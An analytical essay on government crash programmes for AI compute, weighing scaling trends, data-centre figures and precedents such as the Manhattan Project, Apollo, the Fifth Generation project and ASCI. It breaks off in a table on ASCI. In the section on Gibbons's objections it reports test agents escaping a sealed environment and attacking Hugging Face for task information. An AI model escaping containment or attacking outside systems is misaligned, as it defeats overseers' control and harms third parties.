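# State-directed crash programmes for AI compute: how much faster they could make AI, and how rivals would respond

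## What a crash programme for AI compute is

A crash programme for AI compute is a government effort to gather far more computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence, and far sooner, than private firms would on their own, accepting extra cost and waste for the sake of speed. The question is whether a government spending on the scale of a war effort could make powerful AI arrive sooner, and by how much.

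How much a crash programme speeds up AI depends on several steps. The government must turn public money into chips, buildings and electricity. That hardware must then work together on a training run, the single long computation that produces an AI model. The resulting model must be more capable than any the market would have produced by then, and the size of that gain determines how much earlier the capability arrives. Rival states will respond along the way, and their response can shrink the lead or make it more dangerous to hold.

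People attach the phrase "Manhattan Project for AI" to many different things. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, pinned it down with three features. They wrote for Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres. In their definition:

1. The US government starts the project.
2. Private AI resources, compute above all, come together under it (this is consolidation).
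3. Investment in compute reaches roughly the share of gross domestic product (GDP) that the atomic bomb project or the Apollo Moon programme took at its peak. They put those shares at 0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the economy of 2025.

Berg and Ho estimate that such a project could carry out, by the end of 2027, a training run that would otherwise happen about two years later. They deliberately leave open how secret the project would be and how much of the work companies would do, and they assume that the money and political support are available. The second and third features aren't specific to the United States, so the same test works for any government.

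In a crash programme for AI compute, one authority directs pooled compute toward one goal. Such a programme might use all the tools of ordinary technology policy, but those tools don't amount to a crash programme on their own. A subsidy lowers a firm's costs, but the firm keeps the chips and decides what to run on them. Under procurement, the state is one customer among many. Research grants spread modest sums over many teams, none of which could then afford a frontier training run. Export controls limit a rival's supply, which can widen a lead without adding chips at home. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*).

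By that standard, some proposals that borrow the name don't qualify. One is *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen, who wrote it, want the Army to speed up contracting, lend reservists to build data centres and power plants, protect the sites from spies and train workers. Much of the infrastructure would stay commercial, and they set no spending target. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's November 2024 recommendation to Congress, which they cite, was closer to a real crash programme.

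Spending is the feature of a crash programme that has become outdated fastest. In July 2025, 0.8% of GDP still sounded like a national mobilisation. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) estimates that investment in AI-related data centres, computing hardware and networking reached about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) uses a broader measure, the total capital spending of five cloud companies, and finds about $150 billion for the same quarter, or 2% of GDP. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP. These measures count different things and shouldn't be averaged, but on any of them companies already spend at Apollo rates without a government programme.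 A government could still add money, but consolidation is now the feature that separates a crash programme from the boom.

### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.4. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does up to about 2e15 FLOP/s (a 2 followed by 15 zeros) when each number takes up 8 bits. Using 16 bits per number makes the arithmetic more precise but roughly halves the speed, so FLOP/s figures are only comparable when they use the same number format.

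*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, defines training compute as the total arithmetic in a training run. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1e25 FLOP. One H100 at its peak 8-bit speed would need some 340 years to do this. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so Berg and Ho assume they reach 40% of peak. At that rate, about 3,100 H100s could finish in 100 days. Running the trained model to answer users' questions, called inference, takes additional compute and competes for the same chips.

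Companies buy many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is based on specifications, so two clusters with the same count can perform quite differently on a real training run.

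Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys. Nvidia's best AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but the newer chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's count. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the performance that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. Most of that growth came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation. Over a longer period, price-performance has doubled about every two and a half years, or grown around 32% a year. At either rate, a government that spends its whole budget this year gives up the better chips it could have bought next year.

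### Why more compute has tended to mean better models

A language model learns by predicting text, and its "loss" measures how badly it still predicts. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and model size together. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law. The curve that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 is a power law:

L ∝ C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and α a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, while each fixed addition cuts it by less than the last. This is why people in the field talk about compute in factors of ten, and why a crash programme that only doubled the largest training run would hardly be worth the trouble. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that this regularity also lets a developer estimate how much a bigger run will improve a model before paying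 for it.

Compute is less closely linked to how well a model does mathematics or writes software than it is to loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmark scores with training compute for models on a public leaderboard. Among models trained only to predict text, a larger one quite often scored below a smaller one. After post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, the best score at each level of compute rose steadily with compute. This suggests that more compute raises the limit on what a model can do, but developers still have to work to reach that limit. A state could buy the compute quickly, but the work depends on people and on time for experiments.

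The size of a model's pretraining run (the text-prediction stage) is a poor measure of its capability, so a crash programme could carry out an enormous training run of the wrong kind. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 after a very large training run, disappointed many people. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Another step of that size would have meant about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, and OpenAI did not take it. AI kept improving anyway. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, trained to work through a problem before answering. Models without that training have improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning training also uses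 plenty of compute, so this doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

Better algorithms also let developers achieve more with each FLOP. Effective compute captures this by multiplying physical compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a year of research lets developers reach the same capability with a fifth of the arithmetic, a 1e26 FLOP run with the new methods is equivalent to a 5e26 FLOP run with the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models on one capability scale and estimates this yearly gain. Its central estimate is fivefold (95% interval 2 to 10) when calibrated on Meta's LLaMA models and fourfold (1 to 10) when calibrated on LLaMA 2. These wide intervals matter because compute and algorithms together must account for the same observed progress. If compute explains less of it, algorithms must explain more, and a government gains less by buying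 chips. The method also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at small and very large scales, and nobody has data at the scale a crash programme would aim for.

### Where the frontier stands in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months, and the largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period. A crash programme would have to beat this pace, which has been steady. Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

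The recent end of that trend is less certain because companies disclose less than they used to, and Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The largest run in its public estimates is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth since then would put the largest run at about 4e27 FLOP by now, so either a developer has done such a run without disclosing it or growth has fallen below the trend. Part of the growth has also come from longer training runs, whose length has been increasing by about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects frontier developers to hit that limit around 2027. After that, growth has to come from more and better chips.

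The largest known data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 is second at 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle does less computing than Colossus 2 despite using more power because its chips do less work per watt. These are outside estimates, based partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

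The largest single site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the record has since grown 3.3 times a year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.1. Longer training runs contribute a further factor of 1.4 a year. Together these give 4.6, close to the fivefold annual growth of training compute. The match is rough, since the two rates cover different years, but it suggests that when runs stop getting longer, growth will fall back toward the rate at which companies can enlarge their sites, unless they link several sites together. Developers have done this successfully, but only below frontier scale. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and then a jump, with Meta's Hyperion projected to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

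A site's owner can split its compute among many jobs and customers, so a single training run may not use all of it. If SpaceXAI gave all of Colossus 2 to one run for 100 days, at 40% of peak speed, the run would use about 1e28 FLOP, some twenty times as much as Grok 4. Berg and Ho think a national project could manage a run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, twenty times the Colossus 2 run.

Some of the compute for a run like that already exists, spread among competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five best-supplied developers were using in December 2025:

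| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together that is about 6.1 million chips, three and a half times what OpenAI had alone, out of roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide. But these chips were already in use. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's capacity went on inference for around a billion users, and much of the rest went on research and experiments. A government that pooled all the chips for one training run would have to switch off the products and stop the experiments that developers use to work out how to do the run.

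## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo show about speed

Governments have made sacrifices of that size before to reach a goal sooner. The usual precedents are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Most of the figures in this table come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, which compared the two for the US Congressional Research Service. The count of NASA workers comes from Kantor and Whalley (2023), *Moonshot*, an economic study of the space race, and the Manhattan Project's workforce is a commonly quoted round number.

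| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Time from go-ahead to goal | 3.5 years (January 1942 to July 1945) | About 8 years (1961 to July 1969) |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
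| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Peak workforce | About 120,000 | About 411,000 (all of NASA, 1965) |

Published figures for Apollo's share of GDP disagree because some cover all of NASA. Stine estimates that Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in the peak year, 1966, and that Apollo alone was 0.4% of GDP. Kantor and Whalley put NASA's total funding in the mid-1960s at over 0.7% of GDP, close to the 0.8% that Berg and Ho attributed to Apollo. At 0.4% of GDP, an Apollo-sized effort in 2025 would cost about $122 billion a year, the same as a Manhattan-sized one and half what Berg and Ho assumed. By that standard, private spending on AI infrastructure in early 2026 was already about twice Apollo's peak.

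### How the Manhattan Project bought time

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a runaway chain reaction. In 1942 physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium, and nobody had produced either in quantity. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves chemically like the rest, so engineers had to separate it by exploiting a weight difference of little more than 1%. Plutonium had to come from a nuclear reactor, where a little of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists then extract. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, the same month that President Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb.

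The US Army was still testing two ways of making bomb material, enriching uranium and producing plutonium, when it started building factories for both. A more cautious government would have tried both on a small scale first, then built a factory for the better one. Stine explains that nobody knew how well either process would work, so the Army built uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. The Oak Ridge plants used three different ways of separating uranium, and engineers ended up passing partly enriched uranium from one plant to another.

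A simple calculation shows what extra routes are worth. If each route has probability p of working by the deadline, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n routes works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each route has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 50% with one route, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. Each additional route costs roughly as much as the last but adds less. Parallel routes also save time after a failure, since the alternative is already under way. The formula slightly overstates the benefit, because some failures would have affected every route. If a chain reaction had turned out to be too slow to make an explosion, a second factory wouldn't have helped.

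The Army also built plants before scientists had settled how they would work. The chemical company DuPont broke ground at Hanford in 1943, when chemists had made plutonium only in microscopic amounts. Builders put up the largest uranium plant at Oak Ridge while researchers were still arguing about the material for its filters. This could have wasted a great deal of money, and nearly did in 1944, when physicists found that plutonium from reactors would start its chain reaction too early for the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. The laboratory at Los Alamos had to switch to a harder design, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides. Construction at Hanford continued in the meantime, so the plutonium was ready when the new design was.

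Both routes worked. Los Alamos tested the plutonium design in July 1945, and in August the United States used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Either route alone would have produced a bomb that summer. The second route protected against failure and increased the supply of bombs, but it did little to bring the date forward. Crash programmes have to decide what to fund before they can know such things, as this one did in 1942.

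Money alone couldn't get the Manhattan Project everything it needed, because the wartime economy was short of metal and workers. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets at one of the Oak Ridge plants. General Leslie Groves, who took over the project in September 1942, obtained a top priority rating within days, which put its orders ahead of other military orders. Giving one buyer priority makes others wait longer. US law still allows the government to rank orders this way.

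Groves also had unusual freedom. He could commit money without waiting for rival agencies to agree, and Congress barely supervised him. According to Stine, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank check, though they knew almost nothing about it. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost through 1946 was fifteen times that. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap still suggests that the first budget of a crash programme is unreliable.

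### How much of this transfers to compute

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants for enriching uranium and producing plutonium, and only a small part into designing the bomb. An AI crash programme would also spend most of its money on physical infrastructure, such as chips and power stations.

Parallel routes work differently for AI, though, because two training runs would draw on the same chips. A developer that splits its chips evenly between two candidate designs halves the size of each run. Since frontier training compute has been doubling about every five months, that sets each run back by about five months of growth. This is a fairly small delay to accept for a lower risk of committing an enormous run to the wrong design, so a crash programme should probably test some designs in parallel.

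AI companies already build before the science is settled. They order chips and start building data centres years before they know what the models will be able to do or how much they will earn. A government could take bigger risks than they can, but unlike the Army in 1942, it wouldn't be introducing a method that the industry lacks. No company was going to build a plutonium plant on its own account then.

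### How Apollo did it

Apollo had more time than the Manhattan Project and gained speed differently, by contracting most of the work to companies that already had relevant skills. Kantor and Whalley report that NASA's own staff grew from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, while its contractors' workforce grew from 30,500 to 376,700, about 90% of the total. A government agency could not have hired and trained that many people in five years, but aerospace firms could move engineers from other projects.

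NASA also overlapped steps. Engineers had expected to test the Saturn V rocket one stage at a time, but managers decided to fly all three stages together on the first launch, in November 1967, and the launch succeeded. President Kennedy gave the programme the government's highest priority rating in 1962. Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, directed it from 1964 and could hold the contractors to one schedule. Haste also contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967 that killed three astronauts, and NASA didn't fly another crew for 21 months.

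The Manhattan Project and Apollo are a biased sample, because people proposing crash programmes tend to cite the ones that succeeded. Stine, writing for members of Congress who wanted a similar push on energy, provides a partial check by comparing them with federal energy programmes. Between 1975 and 1980, after the oil crisis, the US government spent an average of $7 billion a year (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology. That matched Apollo's yearly average, although energy spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP because the economy had grown. People generally regard the results as much weaker than Apollo's. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to back projects too risky for industry, and it closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and political support declined.

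Stine's explanation is that the energy programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted: a wider range of energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection. Its results also had to appeal to private buyers, whereas the government was the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each responded to a military threat or a rival's success, which sustained their funding. With only three cases, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most, but the comparison suggests that a large budget isn't enough.

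### What the spending did for the economy

Supporters of a crash programme often add that it would pay for itself through new technology. Two careful studies reach rather different results.

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime agency that funded work on radar, penicillin and much else. It also funded the early fission research at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia that became part of the Manhattan Project. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 research contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, government-funded research led to nearly one in eight US patents, more than five times the prewar share.

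*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) divided the country into clusters, each a single technology in a single county, and measured how much of each cluster's patenting in the 1940s came from the agency's contracts. Before the war, patenting grew at similar rates in clusters that later received a lot of money and those that didn't. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than unfunded ones. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, was producing electronics patents at ten times its prewar rate by 1960. The growth didn't depend on the wartime inventors or on further federal money. New firms moved in, and inventors gathered where others were already working.

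NASA gave its contracts to places that were already good at aerospace and might have grown anyway, which made it harder for Kantor and Whalley to isolate the effect of its spending. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list what a space race required, then searched US patents from before 1958 for industries and counties that already worked on those technologies. Matching places were likely to receive NASA money for reasons unrelated to their other prospects. Kantor and Whalley then compared matching and non-matching places from 1947 to 1992.

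NASA spending raised manufacturing output, employment and investment in the space industries. Each dollar paid to contractors was associated with about $1.60 of extra manufacturing value added, about the same as economists find for ordinary government spending. The study found no productivity gains among neighbouring firms. It may understate the gains because it leaves out university research, NASA's own laboratories, effects abroad and everything outside manufacturing. The published version, Kantor and Whalley (2025), calls the economic effects "only modest". Kantor told Florida State University (2026), where he teaches, that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were much narrower than people assume.

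The studies don't strictly contradict each other, since one counts patents and the other counts output and productivity. The wartime agency also spread its money over many technologies with civilian uses, when Washington funded very little research outside agriculture, while NASA bought hardware for one purpose. An AI crash programme that put nearly everything into one training run would look more like NASA in this respect, although the model it produced might have far more civilian uses than a Moon rocket. Neither study measures how much sooner the programme reached its goal. The gains that Gross and Sampat found took decades to build up, so they are evidence about long-run growth rather than acceleration.

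### Is AI enough like the bomb or the Moon landing?

Everyone could tell when the Manhattan Project and Apollo had succeeded, but AI has no equivalent moment. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner, as it did with the space race. A crash programme could set a narrower goal, such as a training run of 2e29 FLOP, but that specifies an input rather than what the resulting AI should be able to do. A testable capability would be a better goal, though the programme would then have to accept that more compute might not be the fastest way to reach it.

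The difference in customers matters even more for speed. In 1942 no company was trying to make an atomic bomb, so almost all of the progress was due to the programme. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and increase the compute in their largest runs about fivefold a year without any government project. If a crash programme made the largest run ten times bigger, it would be about 1.4 years ahead of the market (ln 10 / ln 5). The same tenfold increase would give it a much longer lead if the industry were not growing.

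Adam Tooze, an economic historian, thinks the analogy fails entirely because of the private money in AI. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that greed and financial engineering drive AI, and he repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a good argument against treating AI as a project the state can simply stop, but it is less relevant to whether a state could speed AI up.

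Rebecca Gibbons's objections in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) are about control and safety. It already worries her that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, but voters choose the president, Congress can impeach and officers can refuse an unlawful order. The heads of AI companies make decisions that could harm millions of people without any such checks. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that cover every developer. A government crash programme would partly answer her complaint by putting an elected leader in charge, but it would also concentrate the power further.

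Gibbons's second objection concerns what the US military calls surety, meaning that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control. Governments guard nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as they can. A secret state project wouldn't need to release its models, but her own example shows that keeping a model in-house isn't enough to contain it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing inside a sealed computing environment found a way out and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Gibbons wants to give the government more time to deal with such threats, and a programme whose purpose is speed would give it less. She also recalls that Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter that warned Roosevelt about a German bomb, a threat that turned out to be much further off than Einstein feared.

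### Apollo as the better model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* on the legal and security site Lawfare, accept the case for a national project but want it to copy Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, to be useful across the economy, as electricity is. They think a secret military project would destroy public trust, as the link with bombs did for nuclear power, and start a militarised race with China. They think the United States might lose that race because scaling AI depends on the kind of huge construction projects China is good at.

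Their alternative is an open, civilian-led programme that would help schools and small businesses use AI, pay for research that companies neglect, invest in safety, gather national data, build power stations and conduct diplomacy with China. They put the cost at about 0.4% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year. The Manhattan Project and Apollo reached that share of GDP only in their peak years and averaged less.

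Several of the aims that Chessen and Martell propose are worth pursuing, but I don't think they describe Apollo. Apollo was fast because it had one goal and a deadline, and the government was its only customer. Their list looks more like the energy programme of the 1970s, which had several goals and depended on private users wanting the results. They also rely on Apollo's spin-offs, but Kantor and Whalley's results give little support to the idea that these were large. Their programme might do well at spreading AI through the economy, but it would probably take longer than a narrow project to reach a particular capability.

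### The case for keeping the nuclear analogy

Some writers defend comparing AI to the atomic bomb because the builders' motives seem similar. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) used Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. Their reasons sounded to him much like those AI developers give today. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is possible, somebody will very likely build it. His argument about whether people will build dangerous technology has little bearing on how much a government could speed up the work.

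The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) keeps the analogy but draws lessons about talent and steady research funding, and credits China with applying them. The project did draw on physicists whom universities had already trained, but steady funding fits the history badly, since Stine's figures show the project's funding rising and then falling steeply within five years.

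The defence of the Manhattan Project analogy that bears most on speed is that both efforts face a physical bottleneck, which a government can attack with money and priority. Building a bomb took enormous plants to make enriched uranium or plutonium, as well as knowledge of how a bomb works, and training a frontier model likewise takes chips and electricity as well as know-how. The analogy is weaker in that nobody owned a stock of enriched uranium in 1942, whereas companies already own millions of AI chips and are using them. A government could therefore start much faster than Groves did by taking over existing chips, but it would be taking them from the people most likely to make progress without its involvement.

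Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, adds two practical difficulties in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He points out that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier labs, and doubts that a secret government project could employ them. He also doubts that Americans, many of whom already dislike privately funded data centres, would accept hundreds of billions of dollars in taxes to build more. The Manhattan Project employed many foreign-born scientists, so the staffing problem could be solved, but clearing people to work would take time.

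Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, suggests a different precedent in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Operation Warp Speed was the US programme that helped companies produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Laye cites a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts, who were sceptical that the government could run AI development directly because so much of the talent works in private labs. Under his plan, the government would set goals and tests, coordinate compute and protect the labs from spies, while companies did the work. He is certain that within a year this would produce AI able to do ten years of AI research in one, but he gives no calculation to support the date.

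Under Warp Speed, as in the Manhattan Project, the government paid for production before it knew the product would work. Companies manufactured vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, so that doses would be ready if they did. This saved time because companies would otherwise have waited for the results. AI companies aren't holding back in the same way, so a government guarantee would speed them up only where they still hesitate to build, or where something other than money is in short supply.

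## Earlier government programmes for faster computers

Some government programmes have aimed directly at faster computing, so they are closer precedents than the atomic bomb or the Moon landing. In the 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain paid for new kinds of computer that were supposed to be intelligent, but ordinary commercial machines overtook them. Since the 1990s the US Department of Energy has bought very large computers, built mostly from parts close to what companies already sold, and has had them years before any company did. None of these programmes cost much more than 0.01% of GDP a year, so they are better evidence of which methods work than of what much larger spending could achieve.

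### A rival's announcement

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason. Earlier generations had differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. The new machines would instead differ in how they worked. They would deduce conclusions from stored facts and rules, an approach called logic programming, and many processors would share the work. The ministry measured speed in deductions per second. A typical workstation (a powerful desktop computer) could make about 100,000, and the ministry wanted between 100 million and 1 billion.

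Japan was known for cars and consumer electronics, and its announcement alarmed other governments. Japan invited Britain to take part, but a British delegation that visited in October 1981 decided Britain would do better to copy the approach than to join. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started its own programme in 1983. A group of American companies also set up joint research, as did the European Community.

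| | Fifth Generation (Japan) | Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Alvey Programme (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1982–1994 | 1983–1993 | 1984–1990 |
| Cost | About $320 million | About $1 billion | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public |
| Aim | Parallel computers that reason by logic | A machine that could see, hear, speak and think | A stronger British computer industry |
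| Delivered | Five parallel computers and the software for them | Parallel computers, a self-driving vehicle, military planning software | Research on chips, software and AI, but no single machine |
| The market by the end | Sun workstations and Intel-based computers were faster | One Intel Pentium chip did about 100 million instructions per second | Japan's Fujitsu bought most of ICL, Britain's main computer maker |

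The Japanese project was much smaller than it sounded. IBM spent about ¥370 billion on research and development in 1982 alone, over six times what the project spent in twelve years. The United States then spent about three times as much as Japan. DARPA and the British government responded to Japan's stated ambitions years before anyone could know whether the machines would work. A crash programme for AI compute could likewise provoke rivals as soon as a government announced it.

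DARPA planned the Strategic Computing Initiative rather like Apollo, with companies and universities building separate parts that would eventually fit together into one intelligent system. By 1985 the initiative had 92 projects at 60 institutions, but the parts were never combined, and people inside the programme blamed poor organisation and communication. Jack Schwarz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI research heavily because he didn't expect it to produce useful results soon.

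The plan called for a machine that could carry out 10 billion instructions per second, and speed turned out to be the easier part of the goal. Thinking Machines, a company that DARPA supported, built a parallel computer called the CM-5. In June 1993, one at Los Alamos ran at about 60 billion FLOP/s and topped the first TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. It couldn't see, speak or think, because nobody knew what program would make it do so. The CM-5 shows that a programme can reach its target for computing speed without producing the intended capability, though scaling laws put today's AI developers in a better position than DARPA was in.

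The initiative achieved some of its smaller goals. Its self-driving vehicle led to later work on driverless cars. DART, a program for planning military transport, went into use in 1991, and by some accounts it had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

### Why special-purpose machines lost

The Fifth Generation computers suited logic programs but were of little use for anything else. The project's workstations soon fell behind commercial ones. Much the same happened to American companies that sold "Lisp machines", computers designed around Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research.

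Timing explains much of this. Commercial microprocessors were getting about 50% faster every year. Suppose a government pays for a chip ten times faster than anything on the market, and engineers need four years to design and build it. Commercial chips improve about fivefold in that time, so the remaining advantage is

10 / 1.5^4 ≈ 2

The market erases that advantage in another 20 months. Intel could also spread the cost of each design over millions of chips, which let it bring out a new one every few years, while a government project had to recover the cost from a handful of machines. Intel's customers could keep their existing programs, whereas a new kind of computer needed new software.

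Thinking Machines moved toward ordinary parts. Its first computers used up to 65,536 very simple processors of its own design. The CM-5 used SPARC processors, the kind in Sun's workstations, with extra hardware for arithmetic. The company still filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

The Fifth Generation project also had a problem with its software. Logic programming is attractive because a computer can try one rule, back up if it leads nowhere, and try another. Backing up is hard to coordinate across many processors working at once, so the project's languages made each processor commit to one rule and discard the alternatives. This made parallel computing practical but gave up much of logic programming's appeal. Reviewers for the ministry credited the project with major contributions to parallel computing, though they had an interest in justifying the spending. The project also trained a generation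 of Japanese researchers.

Specialised chips can beat general-purpose processors, and today's AI runs on them. General-purpose processors stopped improving so quickly in the 2000s, when faster clock speeds made them too hot. Nvidia's graphics chips also had a mass market in video games long before AI developers wanted them, so Nvidia could spread its design costs as Intel had. But a government design would now have to beat commercial AI chips, whose price-performance grows by 49% a year on Epoch AI's figure, about as fast as microprocessors improved in the 1980s. A crash programme that began by designing its own chip would face the same race as the Fifth Generation project.

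### The weapons laboratories' computers

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons laboratories needed another way to judge whether ageing warheads still worked. The Department of Energy set up the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), a ten-year programme to develop three-dimensional simulations that could replace the tests (Sandia National Laboratories, *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*). The department expected to spend about $5 billion on it between 1996 and 2004.

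Its first machine, ASCI Red, was also the first computer to exceed 1 teraflop/s (a trillion FLOP/s) on Linpack, the TOP500's test. Linpack times a computer as it solves a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, so its results aren't comparable with the 8-bit figures for AI chips. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000* gives ASCI Red's speed in June 1997 as 1.068 teraflop/s. The previous autumn, a Japanese physics computer held the record at about a third of that speed.

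Intel built ASCI Red from 7,264 computing units, using the same Pentium Pro processors it sold for office computers. Most of the new engineering went into connecting the units. Intel had closed its supercomputer division by the time the machine launched, so the government was buying a type of machine that Intel no longer considered worth selling. The laboratories then ordered machines from IBM and Silicon Graphics, which protected them if one supplier's design failed.

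ASCI was about three years ahead of other public buyers. Parallel.ru's *Top500* (2000), a copy of the June 2000 list, has only two machines above 1 teraflop/s outside the programme, one that IBM built for the US Navy and a Hitachi in Munich. The June 2001 list on Netlib, an online library of mathematical software, has twelve such machines, all belonging to government agencies, public laboratories or universities.

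Companies also bought supercomputers, but they were further behind. Computerworld New Zealand reported around the end of 1999 that 246 of the 500 fastest machines were in commercial use. The largest of these belonged to Charles Schwab, the American brokerage firm.

| TOP500 list | Fastest ASCI machine | Fastest company machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | ASCI Red, 2.38 teraflop/s after an upgrade | Charles Schwab, 0.55 teraflop/s | 4.4 |
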